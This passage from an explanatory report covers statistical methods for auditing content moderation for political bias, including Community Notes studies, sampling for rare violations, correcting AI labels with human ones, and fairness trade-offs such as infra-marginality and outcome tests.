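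False negative rates are less stable, because violations are rare and a few more change the total substantially. Camp B's panel estimated that camp's false negative rate at 17%. With 100 hidden violations, the true rate could be from 11% to 46%.

Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS produced more false positives and fewer false negatives for Black defendants than for white ones. Some of its defenders replied that the groups had different rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues considered a scenario in which the groups reoffended equally often but police missed more of the white reoffenders. For most ways of distributing the missed reoffenders, the gaps in error rates were larger than the published ones. Their main analysis assumes that the labels err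 in one direction only and are correct for Black defendants. They admit this is implausible, and they extend the analysis in a supplement.

Later work covers more kinds of error. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives a general way to test how sensitive a fairness measure is to biased labels and biased selection of cases. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a method for medical images that can spot a group with less reliable labels even when no correct labels exist. The method gives warnings rather than estimates of error. It works when the bias is moderate but fails when the wrong labels look like a genuine pattern in the images. A panel that consistently excuses its own camp might well produce that kind of pattern.

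### What Community Notes show about the two parties

Renault and colleagues used Community Notes to test whether Republicans post more misleading material than Democrats. They took English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024 that flagged posts as misleading, and kept those on posts by users they could assign to a party. That left 218,382 notes on 162,228 posts by 39,140 users. They counted a post as misleading if a note on it reached "helpful" status, which requires agreement among people of differing views.

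| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Share of these notes that became helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful, so Republicans' posts had 2.3 times as many helpful notes. The paper describes the 2.3 as a ratio of flagged posts, but the two parties' totals add up to the number of helpful notes, so a post with two helpful notes probably counts twice.

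The difference in helpfulness remained after adjustment for the topic and for the author's verification, followers and number of posts. Notes on Republicans' posts had about 63% higher odds of being rated helpful. Republicans' posts also received most of the helpful notes on every topic, from 64% on the economy to 82% on health.

The researchers tested two other explanations. The first was that Republicans post more, but in a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", Democrats posted more, even after Musk bought the platform. The second was that more contributors are Democrats, which would lead to more notes on Republicans' posts. The researchers argue that the bridging algorithm would then shrink the gap when it picks the helpful notes. Instead, the gap grew, as Republicans' posts received 60% of proposed notes and 70% of helpful ones.

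That is good evidence against a simple partisan pile-on, though it depends on the algorithm working as intended. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran the algorithm without the ten most active of its 1.3 million raters, and 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their helpful status. Using the same politically labelled posts as Renault and colleagues, they found that raters as a whole leaned slightly Democratic and the most active tenth leaned Republican. However, they inferred a rater's politics from whose posts the rater wanted corrected. If Republicans post more misleading material, fair-minded raters will look like Democrats on this measure.

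**Which posts attract notes.** A post is flagged only if a contributor chooses to write about it, and contributors are not a random sample of users. Martel (2024) found that people with stronger political motives are more active in the programme, and predicted that they would mostly flag posts that are both false and from the other side. Contributors also concentrate on large accounts, according to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025). Widely seen posts by members of each party would therefore be a better denominator than a random sample of posts.

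In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 98,685 English-language posts on which at least five users had asked for a note. Contributors had written one on 54% of them. Political posts had 29% lower odds of getting a note than other posts. Among posts that a language model rated as equally misleading, those by right-leaning accounts had about 11% higher odds of getting a note than those by left-leaning accounts. This suggests some extra scrutiny of the right, but an effect this small could explain only a small part of the 1.5-fold gap in proposed notes.

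The direction of the gap also depends on who selects the posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared American posts at three stages by the political leaning of the accounts that wrote them. Most posts on which users requested notes came from left-leaning accounts, with 42% from right-leaning ones. The right-leaning share was 58% among posts on which contributors proposed notes and 69% among those with helpful notes. The stages are not strictly comparable, because X introduced requests only in July 2024 and proposed notes go back to 2021.

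Deleted posts are also a problem. X's data do not name the author of a post with notes, so researchers have to fetch the post itself, and 18% of these posts were unavailable when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked. Authors are more likely to delete a post once a helpful note appears on it. Among surviving posts with proposed notes, 12.9% of those by right-leaning authors and 8.3% of those by left-leaning authors had a helpful note. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warn that left-leaning authors may delete posts with helpful notes more often. If right-leaning authors deleted none of theirs, left-leaning authors would have to have deleted about 39% of theirs to account for the whole gap. Deletion could easily explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

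**Posts without a helpful note.** Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 85% of proposed notes remained unresolved, while 12% were rated helpful and 3% unhelpful. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, some unresolved notes received too few ratings, and the algorithm blocked others because ratings split along ideological lines. In the United States, 39% of notes about scams were rated helpful, compared with 6% of those about presidential candidates and parties. In the period that Renault and colleagues studied, contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and 13 were rated helpful. Biden's posts may have been mostly accurate, or his critics and supporters may have been unable to agree on the notes.

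The same test of label bias applies to the 2.3-fold gap. For the two parties to have equal numbers of correct helpful notes, 57% of the helpful notes on Republicans' posts would have to be wrong, and none of those on Democrats' posts. That is hard to believe of a system that requires agreement across viewpoints. Missing notes could more easily account for the gap. About 81,000 notes on Democrats' posts never became helpful. The totals would also be equal if 9.5% of these were correct and none of the 117,000 such notes on Republicans' posts were. Such a one-sided outcome is unlikely, but the algorithm leaves far more notes unresolved than it displays.

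Posts without notes are also a poor sample of compliant posts. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. No one had written a note on 84% of them, and X displayed a note on only 3.3%. X does not display notes that say a post is accurate. Community Notes can therefore suggest which camp posts more material that both sides consider misleading, but an auditor cannot use them to estimate either error rate.

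### The objection that the labels already contain the bias

Some researchers conclude that platforms sanction conservatives more because conservatives share more misinformation. A sceptic can ask who decided what counts as misinformation. *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls misinformation a "vague, subjective, and highly contested category" that can easily become a cover for bias against particular opinions. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) made the point more precisely in its response to the FTC's inquiry, arguing that if fact-checkers, researchers or news organisations are biased in how they classify content, a study that uses their labels may find no bias in moderation because the platform shares that bias.

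The objection is sound, and it applies equally when an auditor scores a classifier against verdicts from the same fact-checkers it learned from. But neither Reason nor CSMaP thinks it defeats the research. Reason cites the *Nature* study of Twitter suspensions, in which 970 laypeople, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, rated the trustworthiness of news sites. They gave relatively high marks to both the right-leaning *New York Post* and the *New York Times*, and their lowest marks to sites such as Before It's News. By these ratings, the median user who had posted a Trump hashtag shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user who had posted a Biden one. The pattern held with the Republicans' ratings alone. CSMaP finds Community Notes more convincing than fact-checkers' labels because the notes need agreement among diverse users, and cites the finding that conservatives'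 posts are flagged more often.

These replies make it hard to attribute the whole difference in sharing to liberal bias among fact-checkers, because Republican raters and a cross-party algorithm gave results in the same direction. But the lay panel rated websites, so its labels can't identify a false claim in a post without a link, or an accurate article on an unreliable site. Laypeople may also rate unfamiliar sites lower, which would count against a camp that reads more obscure outlets. Both replies also concern the base rate. Neither group has judged whether the platforms' removals were correct, because the panel never saw the posts that Twitter removed and Community Notes raters work on posts that X has left up.

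## Drawing the sample when violations are rare

Labellers cannot read every post, so an audit estimates error rates from samples. Estimating the rate of missed violations requires very large samples. In the earlier example, the system left up 987,050 of camp A's posts, and 2,000 of them, about one in 494, were violations. An auditor who draws surviving posts at random needs about 49,000 labels to find 100 missed violations. Even then, the estimate has a margin of error of about 20%.

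Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated the cost at other levels of rarity:

| Violations among surviving posts | Random labels for a 20% margin | Random labels for a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |

False removals are much easier to count, because the auditor only has to check the removed posts. Camp A has 12,950 of those, and 38% are compliant. A random sample of 1,000 would estimate that percentage to within about three points.

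### Sampling by score

The classifier has already scored every surviving post, and many of the violations it missed probably scored just below the threshold. Suppose that 1,500 of camp A's missed violations are among the 20,000 highest-scoring survivors, and the other 500 are among the remaining 967,050. The auditor can label a large share of the high-scoring posts and a small share of the rest, then weight each violation found by the number of posts it represents.

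| Surviving posts | Number | Labelled | Violations expected in the sample | Posts that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 20,000 | 2,000 | 150 | 10 |
| The rest | 967,050 | 10,000 | 5 | 96.7 |

The estimate is 150 × 10 + 5 × 96.7 = 1,984 missed violations. Since the system caught 8,000, the estimated false negative rate is 19.9%, very close to the true 20%. Without the weights, the auditor would extrapolate from 155 violations in 12,000 labels and conclude that the system had missed nearly 13,000. The weighted estimate from these 12,000 labels is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 32,000.

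The low-scoring posts contain only a quarter of the missed violations but cause about four fifths of the uncertainty. If the auditor happens to find three violations there instead of five, the estimated false negative rate falls to 18%, and if the auditor finds eight, it rises to 22%. Most of the labels should therefore go to these posts, even though nearly all of them will be compliant. The standard rule is to allocate labels to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. Here that means about 9,700 labels for the low-scoring posts and 2,300 for the high-scoring ones, close to the split in the table.

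The resulting margin of error is about four percentage points. An auditor who does the same for camp B will have used 24,000 labels, and will have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference in false negative rates only if the difference is about eight points or more.

The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the scores are poor, but poor scores make it less precise. Suppose the classifier does not recognise the slurs that are common in camp B, so only 500 of that camp's 2,000 missed violations score highly. The same 12,000 labels then give a margin of error of six points instead of four. The audit is least precise for the camp whose violations the classifier is worst at detecting, so the auditor should sort the posts with a different model if possible.

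Wei and colleagues tested the approach on 1.7 million comments from news sites that already had toxicity labels. They built a crude filter from ten keywords, which caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and sorted the comments it let through with a trained language model. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They recommend dividing posts into groups of equal size by score, labelling a small pilot sample in each group, and using the results to allocate the remaining labels.

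They also tried this on six Reddit communities, with a model trained on comments from a seventh, and cut the labels needed by 15% to 42%. In r/politics, 7% of visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed at most 10% of all such attacks. The 10% is an upper limit because the researchers could not read the removed comments and counted them all as personal attacks.

Pinterest uses a smoother version of the method every day. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, the company gives each post a chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. It adds a small constant to the score so that no post has a zero chance. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

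Favouring high-scoring posts too strongly can widen the confidence interval. In the company's simulation, sampling by the score narrowed the interval by 46%, and sampling by its square narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Sampling by the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself, because a violation found among the rarely sampled posts then represented so many others that it could greatly change the estimate.

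### How many posts a comparison needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula for comparing error rates between groups. For two camps with equal samples and false positive rates a and b, the number of compliant posts needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of reporting a gap that does not exist at the usual 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a gap that does exist, at 80%.

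| False positive rates | Compliant posts needed per camp |
|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1.0% | 4,700 |
| 0.5% and 0.75% | 15,600 |
| 0.5% and 0.6% | 86,000 |
| 0.5% and 0.55% | 328,000 |

To distinguish a false removal rate of 0.5% from one of 0.6%, the auditor compares about 430 false removals in one camp with 516 in the other. The ratio of the rates is 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.06 to 1.36. This shows that the rates differ, but the model specification allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.25, so the verdict would be "undecided" because the interval extends past 1.25. Showing that two camps are equal takes about as large a sample. If both rates are 0.5%, the auditor needs about 84,000 compliant posts per camp for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls between 0.8 and 1.25.

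Comparing false negative rates requires posts that violate the rules. Distinguishing a false negative rate of 20% from one of 25% takes about 1,100 violations per camp. If 1% of posts are violations, finding that many takes about 109,000 random posts per camp. If the camps have similar false negative rates but 1% of one camp's posts and 3% of the other's are violations, the formula for dividing the labels between them assigns about 63% to the camp with fewer violations. Singh and colleagues suggest a small pilot study to estimate the quantities that the formulas need.

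### Labelling only the removed posts

An auditor measuring only false positives doesn't need to label the posts that were left up. When violations are rare, nearly all posts are compliant, so the auditor can estimate the false positive rate by dividing false removals by all posts instead of compliant posts. For camp A, this gives 4,950 / 1,000,000 = 0.495%, against a true rate of 0.5%.

If the platform supplies each camp's total posts and total removals, the auditor only needs to estimate what share of the removals were wrong. Distinguishing a wrongful removal rate of 0.5% of posts from one of 0.6% then takes about 700 labelled removals per camp instead of 86,000 labelled posts. Few outsiders have the totals, but for a company or a regulator, this is the useful audit that needs by far the least labelling.

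A sample of only flagged posts cannot measure missed violations. Medical researchers face the same limit when they compare two screening tests, since they usually examine only patients who test positive. In *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) explain that such a trial cannot show what share of cases either test finds, but it can show which test finds a larger share if the disease is equally common in both groups.

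Random assignment normally makes groups alike, but people can still drop out unevenly. In a trial of cervical screening, more women withdrew from the group assigned to the test that required a clinician, and those women may have been at higher risk. Nobody assigns people to political camps at random, so there is even less reason to assume that the camps have equal base rates of violations. If a platform correctly removes 8,000 violations from one camp and 6,000 from another, it may be missing more of the second camp's violations, or the second camp may have committed fewer.

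### Correcting AI labels with human ones

A language model can label a million posts cheaply, but an auditor who treats its labels as the truth can get the share of posts in each category badly wrong. In tests reported in *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), Mistral labelled 75.2% of a set of tweets as hate speech, when the reference figure was 43.0%. On tweets about abortion, all three models tested understated opposition by labelling opposed posts as neutral. Zephyr put opposition at 27.9%, against a reference figure of 67.5%.

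Rare violations make the problem worse. If a model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant posts, it would flag 1,800 real violations and about 9,850 compliant posts among camp A's surviving posts. Treating every flagged post as a violation would give a false negative rate of 59% instead of 20%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine ones:

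estimate = average AI label over all the posts − average of (AI label − human label) over the posts that people also labelled

For example, a model classifies 46% of camp A's 12,950 removed posts as compliant. People label a random 500 of those posts and find 39% compliant, while the model classifies 47% of the same 500 as compliant. The model's rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 46% − 8 points = 38%. The method makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, and an inaccurate model only widens the confidence interval.

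A later version, *PPI++* (2023), also adjusts how much weight the AI labels receive, so the result is essentially never less precise than using the human labels alone. The saving depends on how well the two sets of labels agree. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that the number of human labels needed falls by roughly R², the squared correlation between AI and human labels, when there are many more AI labels than human ones. Their formula needs only the share of violations and the model's two error rates. Applied to camp A with plausible error rates, it gives these savings:

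| Posts being labelled | Violations among them | Violations the AI catches | Compliant posts the AI wrongly flags | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | 62% | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| High-scoring survivors | 7.5% | 90% | 5% | 50% |
| Other survivors | 0.05% | 90% | 1% | 4% |

The method therefore barely helps with the low-scoring posts, which need the most labels. The model is more useful there for sorting posts. The 11,650 surviving posts that it flags would include 1,800 of the 2,000 missed violations, so the auditor could sample those posts heavily and the others lightly. As a rule of thumb, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which makes the human sample worth about 1.5 times its actual size.

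*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents a related method specifically for comparing error rates between groups. For each group separately, it uses the labelled cases to predict the missing labels from the classifier's score and other information. In two medical audits this cut the variance by about half. Gao and Gronsbell warn that an older method, which assumes a particular mathematical relationship between scores and labels, can produce very precise but wrong estimates.

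An audit can miss unequal error rates if its AI labeller shares the classifier's leanings. Suppose the platform wrongly removes 9,900 of camp A's compliant posts and 4,950 of camp B's, for false positive rates of 1.0% and 0.5%. Half of the false removals in camp A contain a crude but harmless idiom that the classifier mistakes for hate speech. If the auditor's model makes the same mistake, it will label those 4,950 posts as violations. The audit will then count 4,950 false removals in each camp, and the platform will appear to treat the camps equally.

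The auditor can detect the error with human labels, but only by correcting each camp separately. Suppose the system also correctly removes 8,000 violations from each camp. If the auditor pools the human labels and applies one average correction to both camps, the estimated rates are 0.79% and 0.71%, and a twofold gap almost disappears. With separate corrections, the estimates centre on the true rates.

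An AI labeller can also create a gap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) examined comments on TikTok videos from German political parties. Four sets of AI labels all showed a higher share of anti-immigrant comments for the centre-right CDU/CSU than for the far-right AfD. Crowd workers' labels on 5,000 of the comments showed roughly equal shares across parties, with the CDU/CSU no higher than the AfD. CDU/CSU videos often concern migration policy, and the models may have mistaken the subject for hostility. The crowd workers could also be wrong, but an auditor with only AI labels would not have seen the disagreement.

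Using several models helps less than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated that ten AI judges carried only as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. Telling the models to take different political sides also distorts their judgments. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), larger models given a left-wing or right-wing persona were more sensitive to hate speech against their own side.

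Correction also leaves the human labellers' own leanings in place, because it brings the AI labels into line with those labellers' judgments. An auditor with a panel from each camp should therefore run the correction once with each panel's labels.

### The unit of observation

The sample sizes above assume that each post adds independent information. Posts by the same author usually do not, since someone who uses a phrase that confuses the classifier will probably use it again. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

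design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the average number of observations from each source, and r is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when observations from one source are no more alike than any others and 1 when they are identical. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. With 20 posts per account, the maximum in the model specification, and r = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each camp needs about 167,000 compliant posts instead of 86,000.

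Users often accuse TikTok of shadow banning political posts. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, July 2026) tested whether the platform showed one side's videos to fewer people. Ibrahim and Girmay chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, and American immigration enforcement. They found the accounts through Google searches, picked a comparable range of audience sizes for each side, and fixed the list before collecting any data.

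From April 3 to 28, 2026, the researchers' software recorded the plays, likes, comments, shares and saves of each account's recent videos every hour. This produced 556,946 hourly records of 2,753 videos. The researchers used votes from three language models to decide which videos concerned the three topics, and assigned each video the political side of the account that posted it. They measured reach as plays per 1,000 followers. Only 21 videos concerned immigration, too few to support a conclusion.

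The researchers compared the two sides' reach using three units. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides had equal reach.

| Unit | Trump | Israel and Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly record | too small for the software to represent | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| Video | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Account | 0.71 | 0.81 |

A video's play count changes little from one hour to the next. The intraclass correlation was 0.98, so the 173,050 hourly records of relevant videos carried about as much information as 960 independent observations. Those videos came from only 59 accounts. Treating each hourly record as independent therefore greatly overstates the evidence that pro-Trump and pro-Israel videos reached more people relative to their accounts' followers.

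To check the method, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly reassigned the accounts' political sides 3,000 times, which removed any real effect of politics. A sound test should then find a significant gap about 5% of the time. The test on accounts found one 4% of the time, and the test on hourly records found one 95% of the time.

Changing the unit also changed the size of the gap. The study uses Cliff's δ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither side tends to outrank the other. For Trump, δ was 0.40 across videos and 0.08 across accounts. Repeated counting makes a gap look more certain but does not by itself make it larger. δ probably differed because the account with the most relevant videos counts 164 times in a comparison of videos and once in a comparison of accounts.

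The account-level comparison found no gap, but with only 31 accounts for Trump and 25 for Israel and Palestine, it could have missed a large one. At a δ of 0.5, a randomly chosen account from one side would outperform one from the other about three times in four. The test had a 63% to 70% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and a 76% to 89% chance of detecting a δ of 0.6. The confidence intervals for δ run from −0.34 to 0.49 for Trump and from −0.41 to 0.51 for Israel and Palestine.

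The paper's claim to rule out moderate to large effects is somewhat generous. By a common convention, a δ of 0.33 counts as medium and 0.47 as large, so the intervals exclude only effects at the upper end of that range. The study could have missed a moderate difference in reach.

The researchers did find that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos received more likes, shares and saves per view (δ of about 0.5 to 0.6). They take this as proof that the design can detect an effect of that size, and as a sign that these videos had keener audiences. They acknowledge that the result does not rule out suppression. If a platform stopped showing a video to strangers, the remaining viewers would mostly be followers, who are more likely to like it.

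The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one, and plays rise more slowly than followers, so dividing plays by followers makes large accounts look worse. Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. The researchers first recorded pro-Israel videos a median of 128 hours after posting, compared with less than an hour for pro-Palestinian ones. They found no significant difference in reach when they used a model that adjusted for followers and video age, or when they compared only English videos.

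The accounts were hand-picked and do not represent political TikTok as a whole. Play counts reflect both the platform's and viewers' choices, and only internal logs could separate the two. The account-level test is also poor at detecting demotion of individual posts. It uses the play count of each account's median video, and that might have barely changed even if TikTok had demoted a third of the account's videos. The study measured reach without judging whether any video broke a rule, so it cannot show whether any demotions were mistakes.

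Ibrahim and Girmay advise auditors of visibility to identify the independent unit first, and to report the design effect and effective sample size before any test that pools repeated observations. For an audit of individual posts, that means using a statistical model that allows for several posts from the same account. Auditors should also account for audience size, the age of posts, language and region before attributing a gap to politics.

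They also recommend registering the analysis plan in advance and publishing results from every defensible version of it. Their own 24 versions, which varied the unit of analysis, the outcome and the language of the videos, gave 19 significant results, some in opposite directions. All of the versions based on hourly records gave significant results, compared with half of the account-level versions. Auditors should state how small an effect they could have detected, and should claim that the platform caused a gap only if an experiment on the platform assigned the treatment at random.

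## Telling unequal treatment from unequal behaviour

Even with sound labels and a large sample, an auditor can get figures that suggest the platform has opposite biases if the camps break the rule at different rates. One example is camp A and the earlier version of camp B, which has three times as many violations as camp A but the same error rates.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
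| Violations | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Violations removed | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| Violations left up | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Compliant posts removed | 4,950 | 4,850 |
| All removals | 12,950 | 28,850 |
| Share of removals that were mistakes | 38% | 17% |

Camp B's supporters can truthfully say that the platform removes their posts 2.2 times as often as camp A's. Camp A's supporters would also be right to say that removals in their camp are more than twice as likely to be mistakes as removals in camp B, and that the platform leaves up three times as many violations from camp B as from camp A. The platform can correctly reply that it treats compliant posts the same way whoever wrote them.

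Different behaviour explains the whole gap in removals here, but it has to be a larger difference than people might expect. A camp's removal rate is

removal rate = base rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. False removals are almost equally common in both camps, so they dilute the gap, and a threefold difference in violations produces only a 2.2-fold difference in removals. For the same system to remove camp B's posts five times as often, camp B would have to commit about 7.5 times as many violations. Anyone who defends a platform by pointing to the camps' behaviour therefore needs evidence of a behaviour gap that is larger than the removal gap.

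### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

Suppose a camp publishes N posts and has a base rate of p. The system correctly removes (1 − FNR) × p × N of them. If precision is PPV (for "positive predictive value", its name in statistics), then each correct removal comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongful ones. In camp A that is 4,950/8,000, or 0.62. Multiplying the two gives the number of false removals, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N compliant posts gives the false positive rate:

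FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.0101 × 0.619 × 0.8 = 0.5% for camp A and 0.0309 × 0.202 × 0.8 = 0.5% for camp B. Camp B's higher precision offsets its higher base rate. If two camps had the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates would have to differ.

The platform could still try to give both camps the same precision. To lower camp B's precision to camp A's 62% while still catching 80% of camp B's violations, the system would have to remove 14,850 of camp B's compliant posts instead of 4,850. If it instead kept camp B's false positive rate at 0.5%, it would have to miss 74% of the camp's violations. Raising camp A to 83% precision at a false positive rate of 0.5% is impossible, since it would take about 24,500 correct removals and the camp has only 10,000 violations.

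*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that ProPublica had criticised for unequal error rates. COMPAS's developer replied that the high-risk label was about equally precise for Black and white defendants. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

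Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They asked for three things. Scores should be accurate within each group, so that 70% of the cases scoring 0.7 are real ones. Real cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the others. The proof is short. Let y be the average score of a camp's violations and x the average score of its compliant posts. If the scores are accurate, a camp's average score equals its base rate:

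p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and so x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is 1/99 for camp A and 3/97 for camp B, so x and y cannot both be the same in the two camps. They can be the same only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with every violation scoring 1 and every compliant post scoring 0. The same limit applies to approximate versions of the three conditions, and to human judges as well as software.

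If the political camps on a platform behave differently, the platform will fail at least one reasonable test of fairness, so a critic who chooses the test after seeing the results can always find one it fails.

### One threshold, unequal error rates

Error rates can differ even when base rates are equal and the platform applies one standard to everyone. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate and the platform removes every post scoring above 0.5. Camps C and D each publish 100,000 posts, including 1,000 violations. Camp C's violations are mostly blatant, while camp D's supporters write more posts that are hard to judge.

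| Score | Camp C: posts | Camp C: violations | Camp D: posts | Camp D: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 | 400 | 360 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 800 | 480 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| 0 | 98,800 | 0 | 98,400 | 0 |

The results are worse for camp D on every measure:

| | Camp C | Camp D |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.14% | 0.36% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 16% |
| Precision | 87% | 70% |

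Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A double standard shows up in how the platform treats marginal posts, those close to the threshold. Error rates average over all posts, including those far from the threshold, so they also reflect how many marginal posts each camp writes.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that group differences in error rates reflect the mix of cases more than the quality of the decisions. Equalizing the rates would require a separate threshold for each group, which is itself a double standard. If the platform stopped removing camp D's posts that score 0.6, camp D's false positive rate would fall to 0.04%, but the system would miss 64% of camp D's violations and leave up posts from camp D with the same score as posts it removes from camp C.

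They add that a false positive rate can fall without the decisions getting any better. When they blurred the information about Black defendants in the Florida data until the predictions were barely better than guesses, the group's false positive rate fell to that of white defendants. The rate also depends on how many harmless cases are in the denominator. If camp A's members posted another million holiday photos, their false positive rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.25%, although the platform would still have wronged 4,950 authors. An auditor can limit this effect by counting only political posts.

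Infra-marginality is a valid defence for a platform only if camp D's posts really are hard to judge. They may be hard only for this classifier, perhaps because it saw few examples of camp D's language in training. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. Its scores are accurate on average, but it turns down creditworthy people in poor areas because it ignores their incomes and credit histories. An auditor can check for a similar flaw in the classifier by giving trained raters the camp D posts that scored 0.6. If the raters easily separate the 480 violations from the 320 compliant posts, the classifier is at fault. A gap in false positive rates is therefore a good reason to investigate but does not prove a double standard.

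### The outcome test and the threshold test

The economist Gary Becker suggested judging decision-makers by how often their decisions turn out to be right. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes how researchers apply this outcome test to the police. If searches of minority drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the police are probably searching minority drivers on weaker suspicion. An auditor of moderation can apply the same test by comparing precision, the share of removed posts that actually broke the rules. Lower precision in one camp suggests that the platform removes that camp's posts on weaker evidence.

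Infra-marginality can also make this test give the wrong result. In Simoiu and colleagues' example, some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband and the rest a 1% chance, while Black drivers have either a 50% or a 1% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time, so the outcome test wrongly indicates bias against Black drivers.

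Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the outcome test with a simple comparison of decision rates. They prove that, under one condition, at least one of the two tests must be right, so when they agree, their conclusion is correct. In 2.8 million police stops in California, both tests indicated discrimination against Black and Hispanic people. For camps A and B, the tests disagree. Camp B has the higher removal rate, which suggests bias against B, but camp A has the lower precision, which suggests bias against A. The combined test therefore yields no finding of bias, which is the correct result for a system with equal error rates.

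The condition is that one group's share of the cases steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the risk rises. It tends to hold when both groups are about equally hard to judge. Camps C and D don't meet it because camp D wrote 80% of the posts scoring 0.4 and 89% of those scoring 0.6, but only 29% of those scoring 0.9. Camp D has both a higher removal rate and lower precision, so the combined test would indicate bias against it even though the platform used one threshold. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition roughly held in data on lending, law-school admissions, bail and policing, but they did not examine content moderation.

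Simoiu and colleagues' solution, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds themselves. Their model assumes that an officer sees a driver's probability of carrying contraband, searches if it exceeds the threshold for the driver's race, and finds contraband with that probability. They then find the thresholds and the spread of probabilities that best reproduce the search and success rates in many police departments at once. When they applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that infra-marginality could make the outcome test misleading in practice as well as in theory.

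The method needs assumptions about the shape of the spread, because different thresholds can produce identical data. In one illustration, police search 71% of red drivers, with a 39% success rate, and 64% of blue drivers, with a 44% success rate. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which are unfair to red drivers, but they also fit thresholds of 30% and 25%, which are unfair to blue drivers.

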